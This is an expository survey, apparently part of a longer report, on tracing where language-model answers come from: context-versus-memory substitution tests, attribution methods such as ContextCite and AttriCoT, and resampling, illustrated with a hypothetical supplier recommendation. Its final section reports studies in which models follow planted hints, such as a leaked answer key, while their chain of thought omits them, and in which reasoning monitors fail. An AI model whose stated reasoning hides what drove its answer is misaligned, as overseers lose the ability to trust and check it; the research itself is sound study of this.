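A study of a model's internal values supports the explanation that citations follow matching words. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of Uganda, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an unrelated one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to open a citation. Although the question was the same in both runs, swapping the values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore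 or break the citation. The values at the answer mattered less. This suggests that the model cites when a name in the question also appears in the document, through a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. The study tested one small model on short questions built on a single template.

### Changing the fact and asking again

To find out where the answer came from, Abbas and colleagues make the passages disagree with the model's memory:

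1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages. Software finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It skips the case if the number is also in the question.
2. The software replaces the number with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles. By default a false year is 18 to 40 years from the true one.
3. The model answers the same question from the edited passages.
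4. If the new answer gives the false number, the claim counts as contextual. If it gives the original number, the claim counts as parametric. The researchers discard answers that give neither.

Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967, when the passages were edited to date it to 1967. When the passages were edited to date the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model still gave the real year, 1977, and cited three of the passages that contradicted that answer.

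The parametric rate is the number of parametric claims divided by the number of claims whose origin could be determined. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) used the same ratio in earlier substitution tests. Among five sizes of Qwen2.5, the rate was 1.2% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), 8.2% for the 7-billion model and 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, between 89% and 100% of parametric claims carried a citation, about the same as for contextual claims, so the presence of a citation does not show where a claim came from.

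The 8.2% and Khan and Bhuyan's one in seven measure different things about the same Qwen model. The 8.2% is the share of answers that survive a change to the facts, and the one in seven is the share of citations that follow planted words.

#### What the edit leaves behind

The first version of the test produced much higher rates, including 18.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. People who checked a sample of 97 decided cases without seeing the labels disagreed with 18 of them, 15 because the software had edited the passages but not their titles. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text, and a model that answered "2016" could have read it in the heading. After Abbas and colleagues edited the titles and excluded questions that contained the number, the rate fell to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

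Earlier work also suggests that a leftover copy of the original value can make an answer look more independent of the edit than it is. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) gave models genuine documents containing the right answers to questions the models had answered wrongly from memory. The models kept their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, but did so more often when the wrong answer also appeared in the document. The researchers interpret this as memory biasing how a model reads. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) likewise reports that models favoured the original answer when only some of the passages had changed. After every passage had changed, about 2% to 15% of answers still came from memory. Even a thorough search for the number can miss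 indirect clues, such as a birth year and an age from which the model can work out the date.

#### How believable the false value is

The rate also depends on how far the false year is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the two were 2 to 5 years apart and 16.3% when they were 120 to 200 years apart. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so Abbas and colleagues describe the result as resistance to contradicting evidence and treat the smallest change as the best indication of where the answer came from. The rate also rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four. Because the test edits numbers, its rates may not apply to names. The 2021 study found that models kept the original answer more often when it was a number or a date.

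In about a quarter of all its cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false value but questioned it, which the smaller Qwen models almost never did. For example, when asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and could be an error. The researchers count these answers as contextual because they state the passage's value. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

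Three people judged 120 of this model's answers after the titles had been corrected. Their majority verdict matched the automatic label in 82.8% of cases, and any two judges agreed in 75% to 81%. Of the 20 answers where the majority disagreed with the label, 18 were labelled contextual but judged to come from memory. In most of these, the model followed the passage while objecting to it. The judges may have been partly right, since a model can't object to a date without drawing on memory. The claim then comes from both the passage and memory, but the test allows only one source.

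This will matter more with newer models. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4, documents that contradicted facts the models reliably knew. In multiple-choice tests, about a third of responses mentioned the conflict, and those responses were much more likely to keep the remembered answer. An investigator who edits a fact in a document may therefore learn how the model handles suspicious documents rather than how it handled the original.

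### Ten methods on the same claims

The substitution test requires editing the passages and generating a new answer. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods using the test's labels to see whether a score that takes less work could separate parametric claims from contextual ones. The table groups the methods by what they measure and gives their average AUROC over the six models.

| What the method measures | Number of methods | Average AUROC |
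|---|---|---|
| Change in the next-token probabilities at the disputed number, with and without the passages | 2 | 0.79 |
| Change in the probability of the whole sentence or answer, with and without the passages | 2 | 0.67 and 0.70 |
| Effect of individual passages on the sentence's probability | 4 | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether a passage entails the claim | 1 | 0.51 |
| Margin between the answers that memory and the passages favour | 1 | 0.46 |

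Leave-one-out belongs to the third group and averaged 0.61. The researchers also ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.507, no better than guessing. They suspect that redundancy weakens ContextCite, as it does leave-one-out.

The best methods look only at the token where the model writes the disputed number. One of them measures *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many options and near zero when it puts almost all of it on one. Suppose the model is choosing between 1987 and 1991 for Northgate's opening, and with the reviews it gives 1987 a probability of 0.99. The entropy is then 0.08 bits. If the model gives 1987 a probability of 0.9 without the reviews, the entropy is 0.47 bits, so the reviews lower it by 0.39. If it gives both years equal probability without them, the entropy is 1 bit, so the reviews lower it by 0.92. A small change suggests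 that the model already knew the date. Averaging over a whole sentence weakens this signal because most of the words do not depend on the date.

Even a perfect entailment checker can't detect post-rationalization in ordinary use, because the cited passage agrees with the claim. In this experiment, however, the researchers had edited the passages, so none of the 35 parametric claims from Qwen2.5-7B agreed with its cited passage on the disputed number. A good checker should have detected the contradiction, but the entailment model scored 0.532 on this task and, on average, rated the contradicted claims as better supported than the others. The experiment therefore shows that these checkers miss a wrong number in a passage on the right subject.

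### Knowing a fact and using it

The best signal comes almost entirely from what the model would say without the passages. With the passages present, the probability or entropy at the disputed number gave scores close to 0.5 for five of the six models. These models were about equally confident whether they had remembered the number or read it.

This means the signal measures what the model knows. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 of its claims, but it still followed the edited passages in 191 of them (87%). The other 29 were parametric, meaning the model answered from memory. Of the 205 claims whose number it could not produce unaided, 6 were parametric. Knowing a fact therefore makes an answer from memory more than four times as likely, but the model still usually follows the passages. Among the claims whose number the model already knew, where the manager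 most needs an answer, the signal's AUROC was only 0.651.

The 0.79 is also an upper limit for practical use, because it applies only when the investigator knows which number to test. When the researchers scored every number in each answer from Qwen2.5-7B and took the most suspicious one, the AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

#### Attribution scores after the model has learned the text

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) controlled what three open models knew by training them on cybersecurity documents, and compared attribution scores before and after. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all rely on removing text, tended to fall once the model had learned the material. The ranking of passages also changed considerably. The overlap between the old and new rankings was 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

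If a score measures a passage's influence, it should fall once the model knows the fact, because removing the passage then makes less difference. Trinh and colleagues regard this drop as a failure, because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. A low score does not mean the passage is irrelevant, and discarding it would remove evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

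In a second test, each context mixed three passages from the training documents with three that the model had never seen. The researchers used each method's scores to guess which passages came from the training documents, and every method was right about half the time. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because a model can take its answer from a passage in the context even if that passage was also in its training data. A method that measured use without error could therefore still fail this test.

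#### Looking inside the model

Signals from inside the model might do better than its output probabilities. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a small classifier, called a *probe*, on the internal values of three open models. They deleted a name the model knew from some Wikipedia passages, so that the model had to recall it. In other passages they left in a name the model did not know, so that it had to take the name from the text. Neither kind of passage contradicted what the model knew. The best probes told the two cases apart with an F1 score of about 0.96.

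When the passage and the model's memory could both supply the answer, the probe classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passages for a similar share of known facts, 87%, although the questions and methods were different. Both results suggest that a model usually relies on the passage when it could also answer from memory.

But nobody has independent labels for cases where the input and the model's prior knowledge would each suffice, and the probe's training data included no such cases. The probe may partly detect whether the answer's words appear in the context. Brink and colleagues tested for this by putting the answer into an unrelated passage, which lowered the probe's score to 0.724. That is well above chance, so the probe does not rely on matching words alone, but the drop is large enough to cast doubt on the 87.1%. The method also requires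 access to the model's internal values and a new probe for each model.

### When a warning is worth giving

A service could use one of these scores to warn readers that a cited claim may have come from memory. Let *c* be the cost of missing such a claim, divided by the cost of a false warning. If a share *p* of the warnings are right, each warning saves *p* × *c* on average and costs 1 − *p*. It pays only if

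*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *c*)

When the two errors are equally bad, warnings make the citations more honest overall only if more than half of the warnings are right. The best precision that Abbas and colleagues achieved was 0.45, on the 14-billion-parameter model, so warnings did not make the citations more honest overall on any of the six models. High precision is difficult because parametric claims are rare. Qwen2.5-7B had 35 parametric claims and 390 contextual ones, so even a detector that usually ranks parametric claims higher will put many contextual ones near the top.

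A false warning may do little harm, since it only sends a reader to check a sound citation. If missing a parametric claim is three times as bad, warnings are worthwhile when at least a quarter of them are right. At that ratio, the detector reduced the total harm from misses and false warnings by 32% for the 14-billion-parameter model but not at all for the 7-billion one. A simpler rule would be to warn about every claim the model could have made without the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, 13.2% of those warnings would be right, so the rule would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 6.6 times as bad as a false warning.

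### What an edited fact can establish

The substitution test can mislead because editing a fact in the passage may also change how the model works. The passage agrees with the model's memory in the original run but conflicts with it in the edited run. A model might take a date from the original passage but reject the edited date because it conflicts with its memory, and the test would then wrongly classify the original date as parametric. Or the model might write the original date from memory and follow the passage only when the two conflict, in which case the test would wrongly attribute the original date to the passage.

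How often a model follows a statement that contradicts what it knows depends heavily on the set-up. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false statement before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the statement 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered from memory before seeing the false statement, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. They resisted more when the fact was well known. In a separate test, an instruction to use their own knowledge reduced the rate to between 6% and 71% across five models. If the rate measured how often answers come from the input, Claude would answer from memory at most 1% of the time in the first set-up and up to 15% in the second, although the questions and the model's knowledge are the same.

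A rate can also be low because the model never learned the original answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the rate can't distinguish this case from one where the model learned the answer but followed the context instead. Missing knowledge may be why the smallest Qwen model had a rate of 1.2%, and why the rate rose with model size.

The manager could change 1987 to 1991 in every review. If the assistant then writes 1991, it can take the date from the reviews. If it still writes 1987, it can produce the date without them. Neither result shows where the date in the original reply came from. The test also doesn't show why the assistant mentioned Northgate's age at all, which may be because of the second review. To test that, the manager could delete the sentence about the opening and count how often the assistant still mentions the age.

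To check whether the opening date came from memory, the manager can run the assistant several times without the reviews. If it can't say when Northgate opened, the date probably didn't come from memory, though the six exceptions among the 205 claims show that this check can fail. To test the recommendation, the manager can replace Northgate's name with an invented one in the question and in all the reviews. If the assistant recommends the renamed firm just as often, it did not need anything it had learned about Northgate in training.

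## Long outputs, where early text carries the influence forward

Suppose the manager asks the assistant for a full report on the three suppliers, and it writes 600 tokens. The length makes it harder to tell how the fourth review, which reports the fire at Harrow's warehouse, affected the report. A large change in a few words barely affects a score for the whole text, and the end of the report depends on its beginning as well as on the reviews.

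### Choosing what to score

Suppose removing the review lowers the log-probability of a four-token phrase by 6 *nats* (units of natural log-probability), making the phrase about 400 times less likely. The drop averages 1.5 nats per token over the phrase but only 0.01 per token over the whole report, the same as if every token had become 1% less likely. Adding up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them doesn't separate the two cases either, because many tiny changes across the report can add up to as much as one large change in a phrase.

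Dividing by length doesn't change how the five reviews rank for a single passage, because all five scores have the same divisor. It does matter when comparing passages of different lengths or applying one threshold to them. The manager should therefore choose the passage before scoring anything, and report its length with the score.

The phrase that names the firm gives the clearest signal, but someone has to pick it out by hand, whereas software can split a text into sentences. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Anchors* that sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to mix several steps of reasoning. A sentence can still contain several claims. If the assistant writes that Northgate is cheap, dependable and close to the factory, the review may account for only one of those claims.

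A single claim may appear in the summary, the comparison and the conclusion. Once the assistant has named Northgate in the summary, it will almost certainly name it in the conclusion, with or without the review, so a score for the conclusion alone will be close to zero. Scoring the whole answer is useful only for testing whether the review changed anything.

### When the opening settles the recommendation

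Suppose the report opens with what the company should look for in a supplier. With the fourth review in the context, the opening puts security of supply first in 75% of runs and price first in 25%. Without the review, the shares are reversed. Once the opening is written, the review hardly matters:

| Opening | Northgate recommended, with the review | Northgate recommended, without the review |
|---|---|---|
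| Security of supply first | 90% | 89% |
| Price first | 10% | 10% |

The manager's report put security of supply first and recommended Northgate. Teacher-forced scoring keeps that opening, so removing the review lowers the probability of "Northgate" only from 0.90 to 0.89, a score of 0.01. When the assistant writes the report from the beginning, it recommends Northgate 70% of the time with the review (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10) and about 30% of the time without it (0.25 × 0.89 + 0.75 × 0.10).

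The one-point change is the review's *direct effect* on the recommendation, measured with the earlier text held fixed. It shows whether the review still mattered when the assistant reached the recommendation. The 40-point change is the *total effect*, which includes the influence that passes through the earlier text. It shows how much less often the assistant would recommend Northgate if it had never received the review, which is usually what the manager wants to know.

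ContextCite's scores for a selected statement measure direct effects, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute the statement's probability given the response so far. The review's influence on the opening appears in the opening's own score, which is 1.10 because removing the review lowers the opening's probability from 0.75 to 0.25. The score for the whole report is the sum of the scores for its parts, but that sum doesn't show that the opening decided the recommendation. Fixed text can also preserve a copy of the source. If the opening mentions the fire, that news is still in the text the model reads after the review is deleted.

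Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use a standard way of separating the two routes. Their source is a hint, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the text in between is the model's chain of thought. They measure the probability of the hinted answer under different combinations of prompt and text:

natural direct effect = P(hint in prompt, text written without it) − P(no hint, text written without it)

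natural indirect effect = P(no hint, text written with it) − P(no hint, text written without it)

Averaged over openings, the direct effect in the Northgate report is about 0.3 percentage points and the indirect effect is 39.5. The two do not quite add up to the total effect because the review has a direct effect only after an opening about security of supply, and it also makes that opening more common.

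In tests on three small models, Zaman and Srivastava detected an indirect effect of the professor's hint on every set of questions, even using only chains of thought that did not mention the hint. The direct and indirect effects were often similar in size. The direct effect was generally larger when the prompt's metadata gave the answer away, while the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested answer. In one larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning that the text written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely. Measuring only the direct effect can therefore overstate or understate the total effect.

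### Scoring each passage against everything before it

To find where a review entered a long report, the manager needs its direct effect on every paragraph, and each paragraph's effect on the later ones. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduce AttriCoT, which estimates all of these from one set of removals:

1. The software splits the input and the output into *units*. Wei and colleagues split prompts into sentences or lines and outputs at blank lines, merging units where there were more than 100.
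2. It removes one unit at a time, from the input or the output, and passes the rest through the model. A single pass gives the log-probability of every remaining output unit, which the software divides by the unit's number of tokens.
3. For each output unit, it fits a linear equation:

score of unit = base + sum of the weights of the input units present + sum of the weights of the earlier output units present

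Each weight is the estimated influence of one unit on another. Each output unit has a *structural equation*, an equation that gives a variable in terms of its causes.

The model generates no new text, and the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of units. Five reviews and a 12-paragraph report need 18 passes, one over the original and one for each of the 17 units removed. These passes give 126 weights, 60 from reviews to paragraphs and 66 from paragraphs to later paragraphs.

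In AttriCoT's default version, the linear fit adds nothing. Each weight depends on a single removal, so the equation fits exactly and the weight is a leave-one-out score per token. AttriCoT therefore has the same trouble with redundancy as leave-one-out, and redundancy is common in long reports because writers repeat their main points. A second version also removes random pairs of units, which doubles the number of passes, but it scored at most about 1% higher. Random pairs seldom include the two passages that repeat each other. In the 12-paragraph report, 17 random pairs would cover one in eight of the 136 possible pairs.

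#### How well the weights predict removals

Wei and colleagues tested the rankings with *perturbation curves*. For each output unit, they removed the earlier units that a method ranked highest, up to 20% of them, and plotted the fall in the output unit's log-probability. A larger area under the curve means that the method found units the text depended on more. They used four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five sets of questions, and compared AttriCoT with a masking method from *Thought Anchors*. That method removes one sentence at a time and measures how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens shift. The table shows how much larger AttriCoT's area was than that of the better version of the masking method:

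| Questions | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 18% | 19% | 12% | 3% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 13% | 16% | 17% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 14% | 16% | 11% | 9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 12% | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1% | 4% | 0.3% | −0.2% |

AttriCoT performed better in 19 of the 20 comparisons, though the differences on the logic puzzles were small. The test suits AttriCoT because the method's ranking and the curve both use the fall in the log-probability of the text as written. The masking method also counts shifts among words that the model did not choose. The results are good evidence that AttriCoT finds the passages on which the existing wording depends, but they do not show how well it would predict a new report, because every test kept the rest of the original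 output in place.

AttriCoT's weights get smaller as outputs get longer. For DS-Llama-8B, the average weight was 0.21 on GSM8K, where the chains of thought were shortest, and 0.03 on GPQA, where they were among the longest. A threshold chosen on short outputs would therefore miss most of the links in a long one.

#### How reliance on the input changes along the text

Wei and colleagues also measured how much each output unit depended on the prompt, by dividing the average weight of the input units by the average weight of all earlier units. This ratio was high at the start, when the models were restating the problem. It fell as they built on their own text, then rose to a peak between about 50% and 80% of the way through the output. The peak came later on harder problems. The researchers suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer they have already reached, but the researchers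 have not yet confirmed this.

Part of the rise may come from averaging. The influence of earlier output units fell quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off, so a long text accumulates many distant units whose tiny weights lower the average for earlier output. Suppose each of five reviews always has a weight of 0.1, the last three paragraphs have 0.3 each and all earlier ones have 0.02 each. The ratio of the average review weight to the average paragraph weight is about 1.0 after ten paragraphs and 2.7 after fifty, although the reviews' weights have not changed. When Wei and colleagues used sums instead of averages, the input's share mostly declined. Both measures also cover only direct effects, so even if the reviews have a low value near the end of a report, they may still have influenced it through paragraphs already written.

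### Adding up the routes

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, combine direct effects to trace influence back to the prompt. Their method, CAGE, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the others so that the shares for each output passage add up to 1. Suppose the opening owes 80% of its score to the fourth review, and the recommendation owes 90% to the opening and 2% directly to the review. The review's share of the recommendation is 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 74%. If *A* is the table of direct shares and *I* the identity matrix, the shares along all routes are:

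*Y* = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹ = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

The first term covers direct influence, the second covers routes through one intermediate passage, and so on.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on mathematics problems padded with irrelevant sentences and measured how many of the necessary sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE improved on direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, found a similar advantage when tracing statements back through conversations. One pass over the whole conversation recovered 11% to 38% of the original sources, while repeating the attribution for each intermediate message recovered 82% to 94%.

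CAGE's shares don't estimate the total effect. They always add up to 1, so the prompt receives full credit even for a claim the model would have made without any of the reviews. Setting negative scores to zero also hides a review that made the recommendation less likely. *DeltaTrace* (2026) avoids that second problem by combining a source's effects on the reasoning and the answer into one signed score. But the total effect depends on what the assistant would have written in place of the opening, which a score for the existing text can't show.

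### Letting the model continue from a chosen sentence

Resampling measures a sentence's total effect by having the model regenerate everything after it. Bogdan and colleagues keep the text before a chosen sentence, then generate 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 in which the model writes a replacement. They then compare the final answers. A replacement that means much the same as the original shows little about whether the original mattered, so they count only the replacement runs in which the two sentences differ enough in meaning.

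In one example, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first assumed four binary digits for each of the five 6s, which gives 20, but the first 6 is only 110 in binary, so the answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model started converting the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer rose sharply. When forced to answer immediately at that point, the model was never correct. The sentence started the calculation that led to the answer but did not contain the answer itself.

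The *Thought Anchors* study also includes a test that blocks the model's attention to one sentence and measures the direct effect on each later sentence. The test's scores had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the resampling scores. The correlation was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, which have less text between them to carry an indirect effect. Sampling noise lowers both correlations, but the difference between them is consistent with the two methods measuring different effects.

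#### The cost

The replies in that study averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence, each about half the length of the reply on average, would take about 30 million tokens for one reply. Removing each sentence once and scoring the original text would take about 0.6 million tokens, and the model would generate none of them.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, used 1.77 billion tokens to resample answers to 100 multiple-choice questions from two 8-billion-parameter models. With hundreds of continuations at each position, the distribution of final answers barely changed along most of the text but shifted suddenly at a few *forking points*. Most of the jitter in smaller samples was noise, which falls with the square root of the number of continuations. Pooling neighbouring positions between forks located the forks equally well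 with about a quarter of the samples. Testing fewer positions is riskier, because widening the gap between tested positions from 4 to 16 tokens more than doubled the error near forks.

Some influence builds up over many sentences rather than entering at a single point. Macar and colleagues took chains of thought that a model had written with a hint in its prompt, removed the hint, and let the model continue from each sentence 100 times. Across 40 questions, the share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the researchers kept more of the original chain of thought. If a review affects a report in this way, the manager will not find one sentence that explains the recommendation.

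#### Matching sentences when the texts diverge

Counting final recommendations is easy, but the manager may want to know whether the opening led to a sentence in paragraph nine. After resampling, there may be no paragraph nine, or the sentence may appear elsewhere in other words. Bogdan and colleagues search the new text for the sentence most similar to the target and count it as a match if the cosine similarity of the two sentences' embeddings exceeds 0.8. To measure an earlier sentence's influence on the target, they subtract the match rate without the earlier sentence from the rate with it.

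The subtraction removes some chance matches, but long texts produce so many that a real effect of the input can add few more. Embeddings of opposite claims can also be similar. For a specific claim, it is safer to define in advance what counts as the same claim and have a person or a model check each text for it.

Removed content may also come back. If the assistant leaves security of supply out of the opening but raises it in the third paragraph, replacing the opening will appear to have no effect. Macar and colleagues keep resampling until the idea stays out of the whole text, and compare only those runs. This isolates the idea better, but selecting runs this way can bias the comparison, because the assistant may leave out security of supply in just those runs where it was already leaning towards Harrow.

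Restarting can also disturb the text. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy dropped sharply when it resampled from the 200th output token instead of the 25th. The manager can separate this disturbance from the review's effect by restarting from the same point with the review still in the context.

### Tracing one claim in a long report

To find out whether the fourth review led to the recommendation, and by what route, the manager can combine these tests:

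1. Define the claim so that it can be counted, for example "the report recommends Northgate". Reports that recommend nobody need a category of their own. Mark the first place in the original report where the claim appears.
2. Generate at least 20 complete reports with the review and 20 with a neutral replacement, and count the recommendations. The difference estimates the total effect. If there is none, two routes may still have cancelled each other, or another source may have supplied the same news.
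3. Score the original report with the review and with the replacement, and compare the log-probabilities phrase by phrase. A large fall at the claim itself points to a direct effect. Large falls earlier in the report show which passages may have carried the influence.
4. With the review in place, remove each of those earlier passages and score the claim again. If two passages make the same point, remove them together. Keep the passages whose removal makes the claim less likely.
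5. Test the route by exchanging the text. Take 20 openings written with the review, put the neutral replacement in the context, and let the assistant finish each report. Then take 20 openings written with the replacement, restore the review, and do the same.

In the Northgate case, the rates in the last step should be close to 69% and 30%, so the recommendation depends on the opening whether or not the review is still there. The openings should come from the assistant's own runs. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences into a model's reasoning, its decisions hardly changed, but sentences the model itself had written at that point had much larger effects.

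If exchanging the openings explains only part of the difference, the manager can repeat the exchange at the end of a later paragraph. One round takes 40 complete reports, 40 partial ones and a few scoring passes. Resampling 100 times from every sentence of a 30-sentence report would take 3,000 continuations.

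## When the reasoning does not show the influence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose the manager reads the assistant's chain of thought, which compares prices and delivery times, never mentions the fire at Harrow's warehouse, and ends by choosing Northgate. The manager might conclude that the fourth review played no part. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against relying on reasoning this way without further checks, though they would still use it for communication and monitoring. Much of the evidence that reasoning can omit an influence comes from experiments in which researchers plant one and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

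### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. These features changed models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

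Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question with four options and no hint.
2. Software picks one of the three wrong options at random and asks again, with a hint that points to it.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the hint counts as influential. Young drops all other cases.
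4. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the reasoning and decides whether it depends on the hint or merely mentions it.

The five hints that added text changed 10,276 answers, about 34% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4 found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict it. A second classifier, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three models, gave different results:

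| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
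| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for acknowledging hints, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. A percentage for how honest a model's reasoning is therefore means little unless you know which hints the study used and how it judged acknowledgement.

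Newer models also follow simple hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. In *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, Dhoot (2026) measured how often each of 11 models chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it chose that option when given no hint. The difference was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 3 points for gpt-oss-120b.

### What counts as a mention

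The two classifiers disagree most about the professor. The keyword rules accept any reasoning that contains a phrase such as "the professor believes", whereas Claude Sonnet 4 checks whether the reasoning depends on the professor's opinion. So in many cases, the model mentioned the professor, appeared to work out the answer independently, and gave the professor's answer.

A model can also give the wrong cause in its reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) includes, among its cases of unfaithful reasoning, one in which a model justified choosing the television show *Phineas and Ferb* by its popularity.

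The judges may also miss a mention. Young cut the reasoning to 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens, before giving it to the panel, but one model's median reasoning length was 3,818 tokens. If Claude Sonnet 4 received the same shortened text, some of the reasoning recorded in the table as not mentioning the influence may have mentioned it in the part that was cut.

Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. Keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the model only to select an option, so it didn't need to give reasons in its answer.

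### Switches that would have happened anyway

Even a harmless edit to a prompt can change an answer, and Young compared only one run with the hint against one without. The sixth hint, which added no text and only moved the hinted option to the top of the list, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Answers changed to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3%. If 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row were also unrelated to the hint, there was no influence to acknowledge in those cases, and the acknowledgement rate among the remaining switches would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

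Choosing better questions reduces this problem. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model first answers correctly, then adds hints that point to a wrong answer, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, instead estimate how many answers depended on the source. Their measure, the *excess fraction*, is the same as the lower bound on the probability of necessity. By this measure, at least 57% of the Northgate replies depended on the fourth review. If the reasoning used the fire as an argument in only 20% of the Northgate replies, the review influenced at least 37% of them without the reasoning showing it. The calculation can't identify which replies those were.

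Bürger and colleagues studied medical diagnosis by removing one fact about a patient at a time and sampling at least 1,000 chains of thought per condition. A judge model recorded whether the reasoning omitted the fact, restated it or used it. Restating was a separate category because models often begin by listing every fact about the patient. For Qwen3-8B, at least 19% of correct thyroid diagnoses depended on the patient's sex, and 24% on a field called "query on thyroxine", but the reasoning almost never used either one. The model had less than a 1% chance of giving these diagnoses without reasoning first, so the reasoning was not a justification for an answer it had already reached.

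### Silence as incompleteness

Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. They sampled up to 128 chains of thought per question. For the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the hint reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two other models. For hints in metadata or black squares, extra samples made little difference.

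A model can mention an influence rarely and still be likely to mention it at least once across many samples. If each chain of thought has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 of them have an 89% chance of including at least one mention, but someone who reads only one will usually find none. Zaman and Srivastava have better evidence that reasoning can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. When they replaced such reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their set-ups, and in up to 60% in one. Their measurements of indirect effects also suggest that a hint can shape the reasoning without appearing in it.

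### Influence from documents and tools

In most hint tests the hint is in the user's message, but the manager's reviews are documents. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, gave 15 models information about a user's leanings, for example on politics. They put it in either the user's message or a tool result, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. Among the answers that took the user's side, they counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

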